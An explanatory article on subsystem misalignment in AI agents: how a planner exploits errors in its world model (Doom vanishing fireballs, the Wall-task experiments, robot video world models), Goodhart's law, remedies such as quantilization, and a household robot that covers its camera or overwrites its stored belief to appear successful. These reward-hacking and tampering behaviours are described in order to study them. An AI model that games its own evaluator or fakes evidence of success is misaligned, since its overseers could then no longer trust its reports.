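# Subsystem misalignment: agents whose parts work at cross-purposes

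## An agent made of parts, and how the parts come to disagree

Subsystem misalignment occurs when the components of a single agent work against one another, or against the purpose of the whole, even though each does well by its own standard. An agent here is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Engineers often build artificial agents from several components, such as one that estimates what is true, another that judges outcomes, and another that searches for things to do. They can test and improve each component on its own task, but problems arise because the components use one another's outputs. A component that searches hard for plans with a high predicted score will sometimes find plans for which the prediction is wrong, and this doesn't count as a failure at its own task.

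### One decision, followed through four parts

Suppose the owner of a household robot asks it to get the living room clean. The robot has sensors, including a camera. Its world model estimates the current state of the room and predicts the outcome of each action. Its evaluator, trained on photographs that people had rated for tidiness, scores predicted outcomes from 0 to 10. Its planner, also called the decision module, searches for actions and chooses among them.

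The camera picks up crumbs near the table and toys on the rug. The planner tries out some plans on the world model. If the robot vacuums around the toys, only the toys are left, and the evaluator gives the predicted view a 6. If it boxes the toys and then vacuums, the score is 8.8. If it pushes everything under the sofa and vacuums the middle of the floor, the predicted view shows bare carpet and the score is 9.3, so the planner picks this plan.

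No part has malfunctioned. The camera was accurate, the world model predicted correctly where the toys would end up, and the evaluator gave the rating that people really do give to such photographs. In symbols, the robot computed

a* = arg max over a of E[ V(s′) | b, a ]

where b is the world model's estimate of the room as it is now, s′ is the state that would follow action a, V is the evaluator's score, E is an average over the world model's predictions, and "arg max" is the planner's search for the action with the highest result. The actual room does not appear in the formula, only estimates and scores of it.

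| Part | What it passes on | Its own standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Readings | Readings match the light and dirt that reach them |
| World model | An estimate of the present, and predictions | Small error against later readings |
| Evaluator | A score for each predicted outcome | Agreement with people's ratings of photographs |
| Planner | A chosen plan | A high score from the evaluator |

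The makers hope that meeting all four standards together will produce a clean room, which is not itself one of the standards.

Published designs divide the work similarly. The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed an architecture in 2022 that *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes as a cycle of perception, planning and action. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes action sequences, a world model imagines their results and a cost module scores them. LeCun also includes a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the other modules for each task. *ARYA* (2026), which proposes a new world-model architecture, treats DreamerV3 as the template for modern systems of this kind. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning system, meaning it learns from rewards, and has separate components for encoding observations, modelling the state,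 predicting reward and choosing actions. Designs may be becoming more divided. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a gradual move away from the monolithic end-to-end designs that makers of self-driving vehicles adopted early on, partly because engineers want to understand an agent's behaviour as a composition of simpler functions.

The modules in LeCun's design are separate but connected. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, each module can calculate how a small change in its input would alter some objective and pass that information back to the modules upstream. This makes the whole system easy to tune, but it also means that pressure to improve one module's score reaches the others.

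### What it means for a part to have a goal

A part's goal is whatever its designers, or a training or selection process, made it score well on. A part can have such a goal without wanting anything or planning for it. But people use the word "goal" for at least three different facts about a part, and much argument about subsystems comes from switching between them.

Sometimes programmers write the goal directly into the code. LeCun's cost module contains an "intrinsic cost", a fixed formula that represents basic needs such as avoiding pain or hunger and that training cannot change. The robot's instruction to choose the plan with the highest score is another example.

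Sometimes a part gets its goal from training. In LeCun's design, for example, a "critic" learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. Designers choose what to reward during training, but they don't program what the finished network responds to, and the two can differ. The robot's makers rewarded agreement with tidiness ratings, but the network they trained may detect bare carpet instead.

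Sometimes the goal is only a useful description. People say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees because this predicts what the thermostat will do. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a formal version of this idea from MacDermott and colleagues, who call a decision goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that it can be predicted by assuming it optimizes that function. One test case is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so aimless wandering looks just like a search. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives this mouse a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that it gives the same score whatever the mouse does. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, and only shows how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

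Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*: an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat on the wall would carry on as before, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known of the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement, because the finished policy is frozen but the training process adapts.

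The test separates the robot's parts rather neatly. Correct the world model so that it shows toys jamming the vacuum when pushed under the sofa, and the planner chooses another plan. The evaluator, with its weights frozen, gives the same picture the same score whatever that score goes on to cause. So the planner can go looking for weaknesses in the other parts, while they can only have weaknesses. (Continued training would change this for the evaluator and the world model, since the training process adapts even when the finished part does not.)

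### Why an agent in the world has parts at all

The name "subsystem alignment" comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2018 MIRI published their work as a series of illustrated posts, which became the survey paper *Embedded Agency* (2019).

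"Embedded Agency" opens with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and because he is outside it, he can treat himself as indivisible and never has to think about his own workings. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything around her. The best formal theories of ideal agents describe agents like Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine inside a computable world could run it.

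Demski and Garrabrant write that for Emmy there is "no atomic act of 'thinking'". To figure out something she does not yet know how to figure out, she has to break the task into smaller computations, the most basic of which have no intelligence in them. Having parts also lets her examine and improve herself, but it means that a hazard can come from within her. This argument shows that an embedded agent must have parts, but not that those parts will conflict, which Demski and Garrabrant argue separately.

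"Embedded Agency" defines subsystem alignment as "ensuring that subsystems are not working at cross purposes", and that subprocesses do not end up optimizing for goals nobody intended. Its example is an agent with two parts. The epistemic subsystem "just wants accurate beliefs". The instrumental subsystem acts, and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes too capable relative to the epistemic subsystem, it may try to fool the epistemic subsystem.

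The instrumental part has a reason to fool the epistemic part because it can compare its results only with a belief about the world, not with the world itself. It can raise the belief that the room is clean either by cleaning the room or by arranging evidence that suggests the room is clean. As long as the epistemic part detects every such arrangement, only cleaning works. Once the instrumental part can outwit it, arranging the evidence works too, and may well be easier. The design is therefore safe only while the two parts stay roughly matched. Demski and Garrabrant ask instead for "robustness to relative scale", the property of staying safe when one part becomes much more capable than another.

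Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented under Demski and Garrabrant's post *Subsystem Alignment* (2018) that the example leaves out an obvious safeguard, which is to let the epistemic part observe the agent's actions. These are the easiest way to tell honest work from faked evidence. If a world model has a record of the robot taping a photograph over its lens, it should not treat the photograph as evidence about the robot's surroundings. This weakens the example, since many world models in practice receive the agent's actions as input. However, the safeguard works only for actions whose effects the model can predict, and a capable planner may find actions whose effects it can't.

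Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons an agent might be built with parts that work at cross-purposes. First, splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it; an agent building a house, for example, needs a part that works on the stairs. Second, a part that works on a smaller problem cannot contain the whole agent's goal, so it needs some kind of pointer back to that goal, and it is hard to ask for "do X" without in effect asking for "convince the rest of the system that I am doing X". Third, designers who do not know how to write a part themselves search for one that performs well, and the search may find one that is optimizing for something else.

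### Goodhart's law

All three reasons involve the use of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes four ways this happens and illustrates them with basketball, using height as the proxy for skill in all but the causal example. In the regressional form, selecting for the proxy also selects for its error, so a random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player, who is only 6′3″ in Garrabrant's example. In the extremal form, very high values of the proxy occur in unusual circumstances where the old pattern fails. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal form, someone tries to achieve a goal by raising a proxy that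 does not cause it, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller, using skill as the proxy for height. In the adversarial form, another agent games the proxy, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

Demski and Garrabrant add that as optimization increases, the four tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. So a designer who has dealt with the mild ones under light testing has learned rather little about the others.

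### Parts are not little agents

A natural objection is that neither subsystem has desires. A world model makes predictions and an evaluator returns a number, so calling them rivals attributes human motives to software. Demski and Garrabrant concede much of this, writing that treating the two subsystems as discrete agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic".

In the comments under the post, a reader asked how an epistemic part could ever be too strong. Garrabrant described an extreme case in which such a part gives up a little accuracy to gain control over the agent, then uses that control to make the world more predictable by destroying whatever is surprising. He added that he found all of this pretty unrealistic, and that a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction than to fail because a part pursued exactly the goal its programmers had given it.

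Another commenter, nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models for a living, argued that most Goodhart problems in components are everyday engineering problems. One of nostalgebraist's models only chooses which items to show a user. If a superhuman intelligence replaced it but could still only choose items, nostalgebraist argued, not much could go wrong.

David Manheim, who wrote on Goodhart's law with Garrabrant, replied that the difficulty does not depend on how clever a part is. The discussion starts from the assumption that the part cannot be given the full objective, and if so, even a very smart part is pursuing an incomplete target. He also gave examples in which a search for truth does harm without any scheming. In one, a self-driving car is unsure whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour would injure or kill them. It should not run the experiment, even though doing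 so would improve its world model.

The formal work mostly supports Manheim here. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model the regressional form as M = G + noise, where G is the true goal and M is the measure. Selecting for high M is enough to produce it. If the true quality of the robot's plans and the evaluator's error are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, so on average half of its score is error. The extremal form also needs only selection, the causal form needs only an intervention by the optimizer, and only the adversarial form needs a second agent.

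How much damage this does depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, the plan with the highest score is still the best bet, though it tends to turn out worse than its score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds a much worse outcome when large errors are more common. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so picking a higher score tends to get a worse result. The parts' motives are the same in both cases. We have to measure a real evaluator's errors to find out which case it resembles.

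*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also provides some experimental support. The researchers optimized language models against a learned evaluator and observed overoptimization, even though they thought the models were too weak for adversarial strategies to affect the results. They also warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could manipulate the evaluator on purpose.

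So optimization pressure on one part's output is enough to produce a conflict, and in most designs one part's job is to apply that pressure. The planner is a search process by construction, and it can "fool" the world model if its search can reach anything the world model gets wrong. Nostalgebraist's point about narrow outputs still holds, but it applies to the whole system. The robot's evaluator outputs only a single number, but the robot uses that number to choose how to move its arms. The objection keeps most of its force against the more dramatic stories, in which a part conceals a goal of its own or bargains for control, because those need evidence that such parts arise, and Goodhart's law is not evidence of that.

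### The routes to conflict

Some routes to disagreement require only a planner that searches and a world model that makes mistakes. The planner can then exploit the model by choosing actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. In tampering, by contrast, the agent acts on its own sensors, beliefs, scores or learning process so that they indicate success. The pure case is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent choose what its sensors show. Training can cause a similar self-deception without the agent planning it, if it adjusts the world model towards whatever makes the planner's results look good.

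A world model can also cause trouble when its predictions are accurate. People and machines act on forecasts, so a world model trained for accuracy may come to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Two parts that work well together can also stop doing so when only one of them improves. For example, a stronger planner may find plans that its evaluator isn't good enough to judge.

Other conflicts begin when a part has a task or goal of its own. The agent may give a part a subgoal, a smaller task meant to serve the whole, and the part may pursue it at the expense of the whole. A search or training process (the base optimizer) may produce a mesa-optimizer, a part that is itself an optimizer and whose objective may differ from the one the process was searching for. Or the builder may know from the start that a part has its own goals and try to give it an incentive to work honestly, for instance with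 a scoring rule, which rewards a predictor based on what it reported and what then happened.

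## Plans that exploit the world model's errors

A planner can exploit errors in a world model's best estimates without altering the model or covering a camera. It only has to compare many plans and choose the one with the best predicted outcome, because the best predictions are more likely than the rest to contain errors in the plan's favour.

### Why the winning plan is usually overrated

Suppose the household robot's evaluator judges outcomes perfectly, so that the only errors concern what will happen. Suppose also that the world model's errors average out to zero. As in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the score of each plan a is then its true value U(a) plus an error ε(a):

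Û(a) = U(a) + ε(a)

The planner sees only the sum, so a point of error helps a plan win exactly as much as a point of real value. If a* is the plan with the highest score, then

E[ Û(a*) ] = E[ max Û(a) ] ≥ max E[ Û(a) ] = max U(a) ≥ E[ U(a*) ]

where E averages over the different ways the errors could have fallen. The first inequality holds because the maximum can go to a different lucky plan each time, whereas the expression to its right has to stick with one plan. The equality after it holds because the errors average zero, and the last step because no choice beats the best plan. So the chosen plan's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher if the errors can change which plan wins.

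*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the same argument, based on Jensen's inequality, to a decision-maker who minimizes an estimated cost. Statisticians call the effect the optimizer's curse. Both that paper and *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to correct for the effect in randomized experiments, credit it to Smith and Winkler (2006).

The effect grows with the number of plans the planner considers. Suppose every plan is truly worth 0 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A plan chosen at random scores 0 on average. The best of 10 scores about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and all of this is error. With normal errors, the best score grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. With the thicker-tailed errors discussed earlier, it can grow much faster.

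In this example the robot's owner would be disappointed but no worse off, since every plan was worthless anyway. Searching becomes harmful if we add one familiar plan that is truly worth 2 and that the model predicts correctly because the robot has carried it out many times. The rival plans are unfamiliar and worth 0, and the model's errors about them are distributed as before. With 10 rivals, there is a 21% chance that at least one outscores the good plan. With 100 the chance is 90%, and with 1,000 it is close to certain. This happens because the model is more reliable about some plans than others, while the planner compares all the scores as if they were equally reliable. Most learned models are uneven in this way because they are more accurate where they had more training data.

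A world model that is wrong about what happens when the vacuum crosses the edge of the rug will also be wrong in the same way every time the planner evaluates that move, so repeated evaluations do not average the error away. By contrast, *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for agents that learn from imagined experience, random noise in the rewards does little damage if its mean is zero. The training signal remains correct on average, and the extra scatter shrinks as the number of imagined runs grows.

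### Vanishing fireballs

The best-known demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). In its task, a player in the video game Doom has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. A run lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and an agent solves the task if it survives more than 750 steps on average.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random play. They used these to train one network that compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and a second that predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player is about to die. They then trained a controller entirely inside the second network's predictions instead of in the game, using an evolutionary search to make it survive longer there.

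In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all during some runs. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. No such move exists in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 anecdotes about machine learning, and groups it with those in which the objective was fine but the training environment had a flaw.

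Ha and Schmidhuber suggest two reasons. The world model's predictions were only approximate, and were worst in situations that random play had rarely reached. The controller also received the model's hidden state, the numbers that the network carries from one moment to the next. They compare this to letting a player see the game engine's internal memory rather than only the screen. A search can then find movements that push those numbers to values that produce no fireballs.

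The controller had only 1,088 adjustable parameters, while the network it exploited had nearly 1.7 million. It could exploit the larger network because a search was adjusting the controller to score well, and nothing was adjusting the network to prevent the exploitation. Demski and Garrabrant's worry about one part outgrowing another therefore need not involve a contest of intelligence.

To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imagined game less predictable. Their model outputs a probability distribution over what comes next, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the simulation draws from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

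| Temperature | Average survival in the imagined game | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

In the first row, at a temperature of 0.10, the model never enters the state in which fireballs form, so the monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does. The controller got a nearly perfect score in the imagined game without finding a loophole, though the result looks like extreme exploitation. It learned nothing and did slightly worse in the real game than random play. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game. At 1.30, the imagined game was too hard for the controller to learn much from it.

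Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the right setting only by trying the controllers in the real game. The scores also varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556), so 1092, the best of five results, is probably a little too high. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favors those raised by chance, just as choosing the plan with the highest predicted score favors plans that the model overrates.

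### Longer searches and worse plans

The Doom controller learned to exploit its world model's errors over many imagined games, but a planner can exploit such errors within a single decision. Tian, Wen and Li found this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), when they tested world models released by other researchers. These models predict the future in the compressed representation of an image encoder. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to it. The remaining distance is the predicted cost.

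The main planner in their tests uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random sequences of actions and runs each one through the world model. It keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, shifts its sampling towards sequences like those, and draws 300 more. After 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidates, it returns the average of the sequences it is now sampling from.

Researchers normally run only the final plan. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan after every round of search to see whether more search helped. In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. In all 61 problems where a comparison was possible, the model predicted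 a lower cost for the failing plan than for the one that worked.

To find out why, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted costs with their true ones. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real at round 10, but only 44% was real at round 20. This fits the formula above. Early on, the candidates differ greatly in true value, and the search mostly selects for that. Once the search has removed the bad plans, the remaining ones are similar in true value, and error accounts for more of the difference in their predicted costs.

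The test was repeated on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), also samples many candidates and favours those with a low predicted cost. The figures are the share of solved problems that the planner later lost.

| World model and task | Cross-entropy method | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
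| LeWM, Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 47% | not tested |
| LeWM, Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom (another door task) | 7% | 7% |
| LeWM, PushT | 8% | not tested |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | not tested |

The problem is common but far from universal. The same planner with the same family of world model lost half its solutions on one task and none on two others. An agent's design does not seem to be enough to predict whether it will exploit its model, so someone has to run the plans to find out.

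Failing plans are hard to detect from the world model's predictions. Tian and colleagues tested several scores, measuring how often each ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Random guessing would get 0.5. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance between the predicted outcome and the nearest training example, a standard test for unfamiliar inputs, got 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.63. These results are not very surprising, because the planner searches for a plan whose predicted ending resembles the goal, and a picture of the goal is an ordinary picture, so the predicted future looks realistic even when the plan fails in reality.

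Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the training data. In the video frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving one. The model learned both and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because that data contained the same contradiction. The planner still exploited the flaw by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the share of lost problems dropped to 5%.

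This finding means that the study's most dramatic result comes from what was basically a bug, so it is a poor guide to how badly a planner will exploit a model trained on clean data. But real datasets have bugs, the usual check did not catch this one, and the planner exploited it without being given any information about it. No one has shown that wrong labels account for the losses on Reacher or Cube.

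Tian and colleagues propose a repair that checks whether a plan's predicted states match its actions. They trained a small separate network to infer the action that led from one state to the next. During planning, this network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if they differ from the actions it proposed. For example, if a plan calls for a total push of 10 but the predicted states look like the result of a push of 6, something is wrong with the prediction. These world models predict one state for every five actions. Many different sequences of five lead to the same next state, so the network can't recover the individual actions and infers only their sum.

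This check raised success on Wall after 30 rounds from 0.39 to 0.76, without any correction of the data. Success rose from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and from 0.56 to 0.94 with MPPI on JEPA-WM's version of Wall. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. On Reacher the gain was small, from 0.37 to 0.41, possibly because the effects of joint torques don't simply add together. Planners that had not been losing problems did not improve significantly, and some did worse. JEPA-WM's success on PushT, for example, fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

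These experiments all ran in simulators, on small tasks with short plans, and the paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. But an earlier result is consistent with its findings. According to Tian and colleagues, Boney and colleagues showed a case in 2019 in which the true return fell as planning continued, while the predicted return stayed high.

### Robots that practise in generated video

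This problem now has practical importance in robotics. Many robot arms run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Improving one by trial and error on a real arm is slow and can break things, so several groups let it practise in a world model that generates video of what the arm would see. Training then selects for movements that benefit from the world model's errors, as it did in Doom.

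*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a generated video in which a robot arm grasps an object with the real attempt, in which the arm misses. The paper gives two reasons why such errors build up. The world model generates each stretch of video from its own previous output, so small mistakes grow. And as the policy improves, it does things that were rare or absent in the model's training data. As the policy trained, its success rate in the generated videos kept rising, while its rate in LIBERO, the simulator used for testing, lagged behind.

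The main fix was to collect new data with the improved policy and retrain the world model on it. The source of the data mattered more than the amount. With 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy, the method reached an average success rate of 75.8% on two sets of tasks. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

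Some world models are too generous even before anything has optimized against them. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares generated videos of two-armed robot tasks with what happened when a simulator ran the same actions. The baseline models tended to show failed grasps as completed ones. On the line fitted to their results, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. *ProWorld* (2026) reports the same illusion, missed grasps that turn into successful lifts, and reduces it by adding failed attempts to the training data. (How training can make a world model optimistic is a separate matter.)

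The bias can also run the other way. *ViTacWorld* (2026), whose model predicts touch as well as vision, compares 600 real attempts with imagined ones and finds that the model underestimates success by 9 points on average. This does not make the model safe to optimize against. If it marked every plan down by 9 points, the ranking of the plans would stay the same, and so would the planner's choice. The planner can exploit errors that differ from plan to plan. The errors in *ViTacWorld* vary widely and include one of 26 points for one policy on a cucumber-peeling task.

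Still, these flawed models are useful. On a Franka arm, practice in WoVR's world model raised success from 51% to 80%, and on a less precise arm from 16% to 29%, with 30 real attempts per task. An earlier method without WoVR's precautions helped less, reaching 64.5% and 18.9%. In these experiments, exploitation reduced the benefit of practising in a world model but did not eliminate it.

### What each remedy assumes

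Adding noise to the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, works if exploiting the loophole requires precise steering and a good plan does not. A trick that makes a fireball vanish probably depends on precise values inside the model, which noise disrupts. Noise would help much less with the Wall error, because a model that halves every distance still does so on average when its predictions are noisy.

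An ensemble is a group of world models trained separately. The planner can average their predictions, or subtract a penalty where they disagree. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the best of 10,000 worthless plans appears to score 1.7 instead of 3.9. But models trained on the same data share many of their mistakes. If all five share half of their error variance, the best worthless plan appears to score 3.0, and the shared half doesn't show up as disagreement, so the penalty misses it. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors and got a success rate of 0.61, which was better than no remedy but worse than their own check. Ha and Schmidhuber had already noted that models that estimate their own uncertainty help somewhat but don't fully solve the problem.

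A designer can also train a separate network to spot unreliable predictions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, do this for generated robot video. Their detector learned from cases in which they could compare the generated video with what the camera really recorded. During training it gives each stretch of video an unreliability score H between 0 and 1, and the reward R becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

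where α sets how harsh the penalty is. With H = 0.5 and α = 0.3, for example, the policy keeps 85% of its reward. Average success on LIBERO rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for their version of WoVR without the retraining step. On a real G1 robot the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, up from 27, which is too few attempts to say much. This may seem to conflict with the failure of the detection scores on Wall and Cube. However, those scores looked at the predicted outcome or at the actions alone, whereas Chen and colleagues' detector sees both and can notice when they don't match. It has weaknesses of its own: the best value of α varied from task to task, and the researchers describe the quantity it learned to predict as a proxy and no guarantee that the video is physically right.

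Keeping plans close to the training data assumes that the model is right wherever it has data, and that the designer can tell what counts as close. Tian and colleagues tried the simplest version, which limits each action to the range found in the data. On Wall, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 37%. On Cube it stayed at 16%, because the bad plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model got wrong. WoVR instead retrains the model on the improved policy's own attempts, so that the data covers the plans the policy makes. This requires real attempts by a policy that has been practising against the model's errors, which is acceptable for a task like picking up bananas but less so for a dangerous one.

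A consistency check, such as reading the actions back, catches a false prediction only if the prediction contradicts itself somewhere, so one that is wrong but coherent would pass. The check is also a learned part with its own errors, and the planner now searches for plans that satisfy it too. Tian and colleagues' results are weak evidence of this problem. When they doubled the search to 60 rounds with the check in place, success on Wall fell from 0.76 to 0.65, although on Cube it rose slightly.

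Another option is to search less. Stopping early would have raised the success rate on Wall, but only to 0.56, the rate at the best round, and the falling predicted cost gives no sign of when to stop. Many robots instead carry out part of a plan, look at the result and plan again. When Tian and colleagues followed the standard procedure for Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds and allows a second plan, the unmodified planner solved 0.88 of the problems and the check made almost no difference. Replanning works well if the agent can recover from its first mistake, but it can't undo damage such as a broken vase.

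Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 while at MIRI, limits the search in a way that comes with a guarantee. The designer starts from some ordinary way of choosing actions, such as imitating what people do. The agent ranks those ordinary actions by predicted score, but instead of taking the best one, it picks at random from the top fraction f. No action then becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour. If the model overrates ordinary actions by c on average (counting an underestimate as zero), the expected overestimate of the chosen action is therefore at most

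c / f

Suppose the model overestimates the value of ordinary actions by 0.01 on average, and a quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth. Its expected overestimate is at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. For example, the model might be right about 999 actions in every 1,000 and overrate the last one by 10. A planner that takes the highest score will nearly always choose that action and be wrong by 10. A quantilizer picks from the 100 with the highest scores, so it chooses the overrated action one time in a hundred, and its expected error is 0.1. The designer can also estimate the average overestimate in advance by watching ordinary behaviour, without imagining what a powerful search might find.

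The guarantee is most useful when errors are large but rare. In the earlier example, where every plan has an error of standard deviation 1, the average overestimate is about 0.4, so the bound for the top tenth is 4, no better than the result of the full search over 10,000 plans. The method also sacrifices performance because it can only choose things the ordinary behaviour would do fairly often. If random movements almost never lead through the door on Wall, the top tenth of them mostly won't either. The bound also covers only a single choice. A robot that quantilized at each of ten moves could make some sequences ten billion times likelier than under ordinary behaviour. To keep the bound at c/f, it would have to choose the whole plan at once and give up the frequent replanning that worked so well on Wall.

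## Acting on the evidence instead of the world

The planners in the fireball and Wall experiments did well by their own scores because their world models already contained errors. A planner can also score well by making a world model wrong later, and having an accurate world model now helps it do so. A robot that could tape a picture of a clean room over its camera may correctly predict that, if it does, the camera will show a clean room and the floor will stay dirty. Whether it tapes up the picture depends on which of the two predictions goes into its score.

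### Four rules for scoring an action

Suppose the living room is dirty and the household robot can do one of two things. Cleaning costs 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.9. Covering the camera with a picture of a clean room costs 0.05 and cleans nothing. A clean room is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, and the camera is always right when nothing covers it. Let a be the action, o the image the camera gives afterwards, and C the event that the room is really clean. The designers could have the planner score an action in any of these ways, subtracting the cost each time:

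- The observation rule uses the probability that the camera will show a clean room, P(o looks clean | a).
- The prediction rule uses the probability, according to the world model now, that the room will be clean, P(C | a).
- The uninformed-belief rule uses what the world model will believe later, if it receives the image but no record of the action. It has to assume some action a′, in this case that the robot cleaned. The score is the average of P(C | o, a′) over the images that action a would produce.
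- The informed-belief rule also uses the later belief, but of a world model that has a record of the action. The score is the average of P(C | o, a).

| Rule | Cleaning | Picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | Picture |
| Prediction | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | Cleaning |
| Uninformed belief | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | Picture |
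| Informed belief | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | Cleaning |

If the robot cleans, the camera shows a clean room nine times in ten. The world model's later belief that the room is clean is then 1 in those nine cases and 0 in the tenth, which averages 0.9. If the robot tapes the picture over the camera instead, the camera always shows a clean room. A world model that treats the image as the result of cleaning will then always have a belief of 1. If the model has a record of the taping, the image doesn't change its belief that the room is dirty.

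Having the world model assign a higher probability to the robot using the picture does not fix the uninformed-belief rule. Suppose the model considers it equally likely that the robot cleaned and that it used the picture. A clean-looking image then raises its belief to only 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47. But cleaning produces the same image, so the score for cleaning falls too. The picture now scores 0.42 and cleaning 0.23. Raising the probability further never reverses the order, because the picture produces the convincing image more reliably and with less effort.

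The numbers support Rohin Shah's comment that the bigger fault in Demski and Garrabrant's example was that the epistemic part cannot observe the agent's actions. Giving the world model a record of the action changes the robot's choice, even with the same planner. Shah called the point a nitpick, since it does not affect the general claim that parts with different goals may compete.

The prediction rule and the informed-belief rule give the same scores for a general reason. If the planner and the later world model use the same probabilities, then

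Σ P(o | a) P(C | o, a) = P(C | a)

where the sum runs over all the images the camera might give. In other words, an agent that knows what it did, and updates correctly, cannot expect to shift its own belief in a chosen direction by choosing what evidence to produce. Some images would raise the belief and others would lower it, but the average stays at what the agent predicted beforehand.

### Editing the belief itself

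This equation holds only if the later belief comes from the evidence. A robot that stores its belief in memory can also overwrite the stored number with 1. Suppose this edit also carries a penalty of 0.05. If the planner scores the number that memory will hold, the edit gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, a higher score than cleaning gets. The world model has a complete record of the robot's actions, including the edit, but the score no longer depends on that record.

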